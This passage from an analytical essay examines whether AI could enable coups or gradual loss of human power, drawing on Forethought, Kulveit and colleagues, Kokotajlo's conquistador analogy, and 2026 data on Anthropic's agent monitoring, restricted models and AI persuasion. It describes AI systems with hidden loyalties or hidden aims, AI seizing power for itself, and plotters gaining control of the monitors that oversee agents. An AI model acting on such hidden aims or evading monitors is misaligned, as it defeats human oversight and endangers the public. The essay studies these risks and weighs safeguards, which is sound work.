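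Makers of fighter planes and tanks have long had the means to arm a coup, but Davidson told Filan that he did not know of any that had used their own weapons to stage one. He suggested that a manufacturer would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons and rival manufacturers to join in. AI could remove the need for soldiers, and a single company might come to supply the AI behind most weapons. However, arms manufacturers may simply have been content with a government that bought their products, and so had little reason to stage a coup.

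The remaining route is for a few people to keep the most capable AI for themselves. Companies already use new systems internally for months before releasing them. Forethought argues that if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become enormous. The people with access could then develop weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their political opponents. Davidson was less sure this would be enough by itself. He told Filan that the most obvious way for such a group to use its advantage would be to get AI systems loyal to it into the army and government.

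AI could also assist an ordinary coup. Forethought draws on Singh's finding that plotters succeed by making victory look settled. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at the same time that the coup had broad support. Plotters would still need followers, but they would have a new way to win them over.

### How much fewer people would help

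Suppose a plot needs twenty people, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. The chance that they all cooperate is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 12 per cent. If AI did the work of seventeen of them, the chance that the other three all cooperated would be 73 per cent. In general, if n people each cooperate with probability p:

chance that everyone cooperates = pⁿ

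| How people decide | Three people needed | Twenty people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each 50 per cent likely to cooperate | 12.5 per cent | About one in a million |
| Independently, each 90 per cent likely to cooperate | 73 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Independently, each 99 per cent likely to cooperate | 97 per cent | 82 per cent |
| All alike, with a 90 per cent chance that they cooperate | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

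A plotter would gain a great deal from using AI to replace soldiers who would probably refuse to take part, but little from replacing devoted followers. This supports Forethought's concern about established democracies, where most soldiers would refuse to join a coup.

The last row shows the example's main weakness, which is that it treats people's decisions as independent. People choosing sides watch one another, as in the coordination game, so their decisions are linked. If they all decided alike, a plot that needed twenty people would be no riskier than one that needed three. Real groups fall somewhere between these two extremes, so the advantage of a smaller plot is probably less than the jump from 12 to 73 per cent.

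The example also assumes that nobody is replaceable. If any eighteen of the twenty would do, the chance of getting enough help rises from 12 to 68 per cent. But somebody who refuses may warn the government, and then a single refusal can ruin the plot.

Copies of one AI model behave much more alike than people do. If a thousand soldiers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order, some would almost certainly refuse. A thousand robots running the same model would probably nearly all obey or nearly all refuse. The plotter would no longer have to worry about a few doubters, but if the developer had trained the model to refuse such orders, every robot could stop at once. If a plot needed three people who each had a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, and a model with only a 10 per cent chance of obeying, it would secure all four only about 7 per cent of the time.

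The outcome could therefore depend on how somebody trained the model years earlier. Copies might still behave differently if they received different information, and a model that refused in every test could comply in a situation nobody had foreseen. A plotter who controlled the training could also remove the model's tendency to refuse, which a general cannot do with conscripts.

### AI as a change in structure

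A structuralist could accept most of this argument, because rulers' dependence on workers and soldiers is a structural condition, and AI would make coups easier by changing it. Once the AI systems were in place, though, one person's decision might be enough to seize power, so individual agency would matter more than it did in Petrograd or Accra.

AI could also change who rules after a coup. Coup leaders normally have to share power with their helpers, who may later remove them. Forethought warns that a leader with a loyal AI workforce could use it to replace even close allies.

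*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of power without any plotters. It argues that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly make things that working people want to buy. If AI did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens.

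In this account, competition drives the change, because companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that did not, and governments would face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one area to weaken people's defences in another, because companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. The economy might keep growing, which would make the losses harder to notice.

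States that rely on oil revenue provide a partial test. The shah of Iran did not need his subjects' taxes, but he fell after many soldiers and oil workers stopped cooperating. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. These cases suggest that a government can stop depending on its people in one way without escaping their control. They do not refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns a world where governments depend on their people for almost nothing, a situation no country has ever been in.

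Hadshar later gave more attention to gradual change. In December 2025 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gain control of the most important decisions without a coup. In her American example, elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems owned by large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters support whoever promises the best payments from the state, while a few people behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment.

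Qureshi asked whether people who deliberately sought power were more worrying than structural forces. Hadshar said she found the distinction confusing but would agree if she had to choose. She expected powerful people to go on acting strategically, as they do now. Her gradual scenario therefore still includes people who want power, but they pursue it through deals, propaganda and wealth instead of robot armies.

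Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. Lawson similarly objected that structural theories of revolution separate conditions from the people who act in them. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people will respond to what they think AI means, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank. By this reasoning, fear of an AI-enabled coup could lead to new laws against one, or provoke someone into staging an ordinary coup first.

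This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain why resistance would be difficult. But they do not show that it would fail, and workers and voters would still have considerable power in the early stages. Jedlička makes a good case that more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but does not show how likely each one is.

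### Objections to an AI-enabled coup

Other people would have AI too, and Forethought accepts that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar systems. Much of its argument therefore depends on a few people getting far ahead. It expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading companies and thinks governments might merge AI projects for security reasons. Rising costs may not have that effect, and governments could decide not to merge projects.

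Equal access to AI would be less of an obstacle to a president who controlled the army's robots. Davidson pointed out to Filan that rivals could not simply install their own software on government-owned machines. This is a good reply, but it applies only after an army has bought the robots.

Armies may be slow to automate their forces. Forethought expects their caution to weaken if a rival power is automating, and it notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Davidson told Filan that 10 per cent of an army's AI systems might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. That condition matters, because loyal troops helped defeat the recent attempts in Benin and Niger. Officers might also be more willing to fire on robots than on soldiers from their own army.

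A further difficulty, which Davidson himself raised with Filan, is that a company trying to control an army secretly might find it impossible to build hidden control into all of the army's systems. A real army would have hundreds of specialised systems rather than identical robots running one program, and people already looking for foreign spies would check the designs.

The law now prevents coups only when enough people are willing to uphold it. Robots would uphold it only if somebody designed them to, and existing law may not require that. Filan suggested that a president could make a serious legal case for robots that simply followed his orders. Davidson thought such robots would violate the intention of the American constitution, but he was not confident that the text ruled them out. A legislature could remove the doubt by passing a law before the army bought any robots, when refusing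 the president would be much safer than afterwards.

Defenders could use AI to find weaknesses in military systems before plotters do, or to detect suspicious activity inside AI companies. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might also help the majority coordinate more quickly, although the same tools could help people planning a coup. The majority may benefit more, because a small group of plotters can already coordinate fairly easily.

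Plotters would also have to trust their own machines. Filan argued that anyone who made an AI system secretly loyal would know that it could hide its aims, and should worry that it was hiding some from its maker. Even a 5 per cent chance of this might deter a company head who already had a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company selling its systems widely would already have accepted much of that risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to spread them faster than other companies did, and that a company worried about its systems' aims would hesitate to do this. Evidence of the secret loyalty might also survive until someone developed a better test, perhaps years later.

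Human guards can also turn on a ruler, as they did in Niger in 2023, but replacing them with machines would not necessarily remove that risk. Forethought warns that after a coup succeeds, AI systems with their own aims might take power from its leader.

Most of these objections are stronger against a secret coup by a company than against a self-coup by a president, who already has lawful authority over the army and can openly demand its robots' loyalty. Davidson told Filan that the danger of a self-coup was very large in countries that were already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders had removed many of the obstacles, and a structuralist would expect the same.

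### The conquistadors as a precedent

No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so estimates of its likelihood must rest partly on analogy. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how small European forces won control of much larger societies in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage with 168 soldiers. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

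Kokotajlo argued that these men had only somewhat better technology than their opponents, but also more experience of strategy and diplomacy. He concluded that an AI system might not need godlike powers to take over either. Unlike Forethought, he was mainly concerned with an AI system seizing power for itself, but the precedent would also apply to people with AI advisers.

Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final attack on the capital, and Pizarro found the Inca empire suffering from a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo then limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, not to rule whole empires, and he had more support from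 home.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the conquerors relied on local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final attack with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of his army. Many of the local warriors had joined him because they resented Aztec rule. Afonso also depended on allies he won by exploiting local conflicts. The conquests show how much a small, skilful group can achieve by recruiting followers in a divided society, but not that it can manage without them. Kokotajlo partly anticipated this objection when he suggested imagining a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, instead of one between humans and robots.

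Kokotajlo also denied that he had picked only convenient cases, pointing out that the Spanish had conquered the two largest empires in the Americas. But Spanish expeditions failed elsewhere. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with weapons similar to those used in the two conquests. They found no rich empire with a ruler to take hostage, and only four are known to have survived.

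### Safeguards and what they assume

Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. It also recommends that independent auditors check the systems and that armies buy them from several suppliers. These measures would make a coup harder for anyone to attempt. Forethought thinks they could prevent most attempts, because many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. Someone who thinks exceptional leaders create their own chances would expect less from these measures, since such a leader might get them removed.

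Two of Forethought's suggestions would restore some of the dependence on people that AI removes. One is to make large groups of autonomous weapons wait for several officials to approve an order. The other, which Forethought offers more tentatively, is to have only human soldiers respond to a rebellion by the country's own citizens. Requiring more approvals helps only if the officials decide independently, and they might not if they all owe their jobs to the president.

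Kulveit and colleagues would regard all this as insufficient, because people could lose their influence without any coup. They want researchers to measure that loss and find ways to protect people's influence, though they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss. Unlike Forethought's main concern, the loss they predict would happen even in countries whose governments had blocked every plot, as the economy and the state came to depend less on citizens. If such countries automated most work and their governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

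A safeguard against one group can also strengthen another. Hadshar told Qureshi that checking AI systems for hidden loyalties might prevent a coup by a company, but could also stop a well-meaning company from disabling systems that a government was misusing. Similarly, officials could abuse government oversight of AI companies to seize power themselves.

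## What has been measured about AI and political power so far

No known seizure of power up to December 2026 depended on advanced AI. Recent attempts relied on people at nearly every step. In Benin in December 2025, masked men attacked the house of General Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff, who fought them for 45 minutes. Digi24's *Voodoo, răpiri și trădare*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the soldiers who supposedly came to rescue him were part of the plot and beat him unconscious. AI might have helped to plan the raid, but the deception worked because Issa's side still trusted those soldiers.

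So far, AI's most visible role in coup politics has been to fake news of coups. News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) describes several invented stories that fact-checkers found in 2025. One was a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, of a supposed military attaché exposing a plot. Local media then reported that the security forces had foiled a plot on 3 January 2026, but two days later the government had published no details, and readers had good reason to doubt the report. Singh thinks coups succeed when plotters look as if they have already won, and a convincing fake could help them do so. But officers who have seen many fakes may disbelieve a genuine announcement, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

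Without a complete case to study, researchers can test only separate links in the argument for AI-enabled coups.

### How much work AI does at Anthropic

A plotter who wants to manage without staff needs AI that can do skilled work from start to finish. Some of the most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none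 was at level 5.

Anthropic produced these figures from its own internal records, including workplace messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a Claude-based agent sorted 15,000 tasks. Claude was therefore assessing its own work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk.

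Even if the tasks Claude leads needed no people and every task took equally long, a team of 100 would still need about 74 people. In practice, people supervise the tasks Claude leads, and they can refuse to continue or report what they see.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more relevant to a secret plot. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction, were working on its main internal platform at any moment. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Forethought feared that few people could notice a hidden loyalty once AI did most of a company's research. At Anthropic, human reviewers already see very little of what the agents do, although supervisors also check results and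 the monitors may catch things that people would miss. A plotter inside such a company would therefore have a strong reason to try to control the monitors.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has independently assessed how far AI speeds up Anthropic's work. It spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant rather than alone.

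Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, reporting in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for its use of a staff survey, citing sample size and framing.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could also be compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because some work does not get faster. Engineers call the relationship Amdahl's law:

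overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share speeded up ÷ its speed-up)

If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A ruler faces the same limit, since he still needs enough people to do the tasks that AI cannot. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which would be a far greater change than anything METR measured.

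Software research is unusually easy to automate because the work is already on computers and a program can often check the result. Tax offices and police forces, by contrast, have to make people comply. No comparable measurement for a government department is publicly known. The evidence therefore shows that a small technical team can do more with AI, but not that a president could govern without civil servants.

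### Autonomous weapons and the soldiers behind them

Robots have moved many soldiers away from the front but have not made them unnecessary. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv without infantry, using drones and ground robots that people controlled from a distance. Some drones used in the war can stay locked on a target after losing their radio link, but a person has usually chosen the target and launched the drone.

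In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. A US directive revised in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This keeps people involved, but it does not require machines to refuse illegal orders from someone with lawful authority, a gap that worries Forethought.

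For a coup, the number of robots matters less than the number of people who must cooperate before the robots can act. A drone operator far from the fighting can refuse an order as easily as an infantryman, and perhaps more easily because he is in less danger. If one operator controlled a hundred machines, there would be fewer people to refuse. Published data on weapons purchases rarely include the number of machines per operator. They also give little indication of whether machines built to destroy vehicles could clear a square of protesters without killing them, which Davidson expected robots to do in a self-coup.

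No army is known to have a robot force that could hold a capital without soldiers, so this part of the argument still rests on forecasts.

### Who can use the strongest models

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software largely by itself. Anthropic gave access to its own staff, a small group of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model to repair their systems. In September OpenAI also limited the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. So a few organisations control access to some of the most dangerous capabilities, at least for a time.

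A plotter with exclusive access to the best AI models for hacking may have only a short time to use that advantage. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. That estimate concerns general ability, so the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter.

Outsiders can also measure only the models they can test. METR learned of three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November, so the company had had the first for more than three months. If open models trail released ones by four months, people inside the company may be seven months or more ahead of anyone relying on an open model.

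A lead also becomes more valuable when progress speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. This advantage is still far smaller than the enormous one Forethought suggested might follow if AI greatly accelerated its own development. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

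The public may not know when a lead is growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump with Mythos. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

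Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defending the removal on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but secrecy that slows a company's rivals also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far ahead the company is, which they would need to know to guard against a coup from within it.

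### What Mythos means for the risk of a coup

Mythos turned a largely theoretical discussion into one about an existing model. The argument for greater concern is that plots could succeed with fewer people. A small group with such a model could find weaknesses in communications, power supplies or government computers without employing many expert hackers. The group might then cause disruption during a disputed election or another crisis. If armies later relied on autonomous weapons, plotters might use the same skill to disable some and take over others.

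This is close to Malaparte's view of the coup as a technical matter and has the same weakness. Hackers who shut down a telephone exchange would still need people to obey them the next morning. A blackout could turn people against a government, as power cuts did in Madagascar, but could also cut plotters off from the officers they were trying to convince. Hacking the army's robots is potentially more serious because it would give plotters force as well as cause confusion, but it requires an army that already depends on robots.

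The main counterargument is Project Glasswing, which lets the owners of important systems repair them before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic expected this work to take years, whereas Epoch estimated the gap at about four months. Glasswing can therefore protect the most important systems first, but many others will probably still be vulnerable when comparable models spread.

Glasswing also gives a private company a good deal of influence over national security. Anthropic says its own analyses of cyber threats feed into the project. Unelected people decide which banks, hospitals or countries receive early protection. Because of this influence, plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate the company, and a government might try to take control of it. On this view, a struggle over who has access to the model is a nearer danger than a model that carries out a coup by itself.

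Wider access to Mythos would reduce the company's influence but give more people a dangerous tool, while tighter restrictions would do the reverse. Neither the company's influence nor the tool's danger shows that the overall risk of a coup has risen, because defenders also gained from Mythos and nobody has measured whether they gained more than attackers. At most, the evidence shows that a small group can now do more damage to computer systems than before.

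### Persuasion by AI and by people

Plotters who cannot replace their followers might still use AI to recruit them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

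The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
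| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the average for AI.

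AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart. Similarly, false reports of desertions may have helped to defeat the 1991 coup in Moscow.

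In the remaining experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a neutral conversation. AI can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders and both effects on donations had become too small to detect. This is a serious limit for a government that wants lasting support, unless repeated conversations renew the effect. It matters less in a coup, because plotters may need officers to stay in their barracks for only one night.

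But these experiments measured agreement with policies, whereas an officer choosing sides in a coup mainly has to judge who will win. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to persuaders people already know and trust.

Both sides in a coup could use AI to persuade people. If their systems were equally good, the advantage might go to the companies that supplied them, since a supplier can decide what its models can be used to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility about politics in general, but it would matter especially in a coup because neither side would have time to switch suppliers.

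### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps rulers stay in power comes from facial recognition, an older technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

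Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether cameras bought after one protest help prevent the next, much as the studies of rainfall and coups did. People protest more readily in some kinds of weather than in others. Weather that usually favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, so repression and technical progress seem to have supported each other.

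Although local governments could not control the weather, they chose what to buy. One that bought cameras may also have hired more police or monitored the internet more closely, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these measures. News reports of unrest in China are also incomplete, and places with strong surveillance may be better at keeping protests out of the news.

In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within two weeks. Surveillance did not prevent these sudden, nationwide protests, but participants later described police tracing them through phone data and cameras. In Kuran's terms, surveillance probably raised many people's thresholds for protesting without removing the possibility of a cascade.

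Beraja and colleagues studied civilian protests in China, not plots inside the army. A ruler could use similar tools to watch his officers' movements and messages, as a new form of coup-proofing. This might prevent many coup attempts, because conspirators have to talk to one another. The surveillance might also anger loyal officers, as Niger's favoured presidential guard seems to have angered the regular army.

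### Changes in conditions and changes in organisation

Surveillance is the clearest example of a changed structural condition, because protesters cannot remove a city's cameras in the week before a march. It mainly helps whoever already governs, so it makes a revolt from below harder and may make a self-coup easier. Autonomous weapons would be a much larger change of the same kind if armies came to depend on them, but soldiers still control them and can refuse to use them.

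The findings on research and persuasion are mostly about stronger organisation. They suggest that AI lets a group do more work, or win over more people, with the same number of members, which is the effect Lenin and Selznick expected from discipline and full-time commitment. But a rival can obtain AI much faster than it can train a disciplined party, unless somebody restricts access.

Restricting access to a powerful AI model is a deliberate choice by the companies that control it, but for everyone else it is a structural condition that they cannot change at short notice. It could favour either plotters or defenders, depending on whom the companies trust with access.

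Researchers have trained AI models to conceal an aim, but no publicly known case involves a hidden loyalty to a political leader. According to an August 2026 investigation listed in METR's *Featured Research*, AI agents worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, though not in an attempt to take power.

Several links in the argument have no direct evidence at all.

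| Untested claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| A government could function after its officials refused to work | A ministry that used AI to keep running through a long strike |
| Military robots would obey an illegal order | Independent tests of which orders they accept |
| AI could win over officers during a coup | A military exercise in which officers choose sides with and without messages from AI |
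| Hackers could defeat a government without support in the army | A successful seizure of power of this kind |
| A hidden loyalty could spread into an army's systems | Checks of military AI by people independent of its maker and its commander |

Armies and legislatures could collect most of this evidence without waiting for a coup. The test of illegal orders is probably the most urgent, because its results would be most useful before an army buys large numbers of robots.
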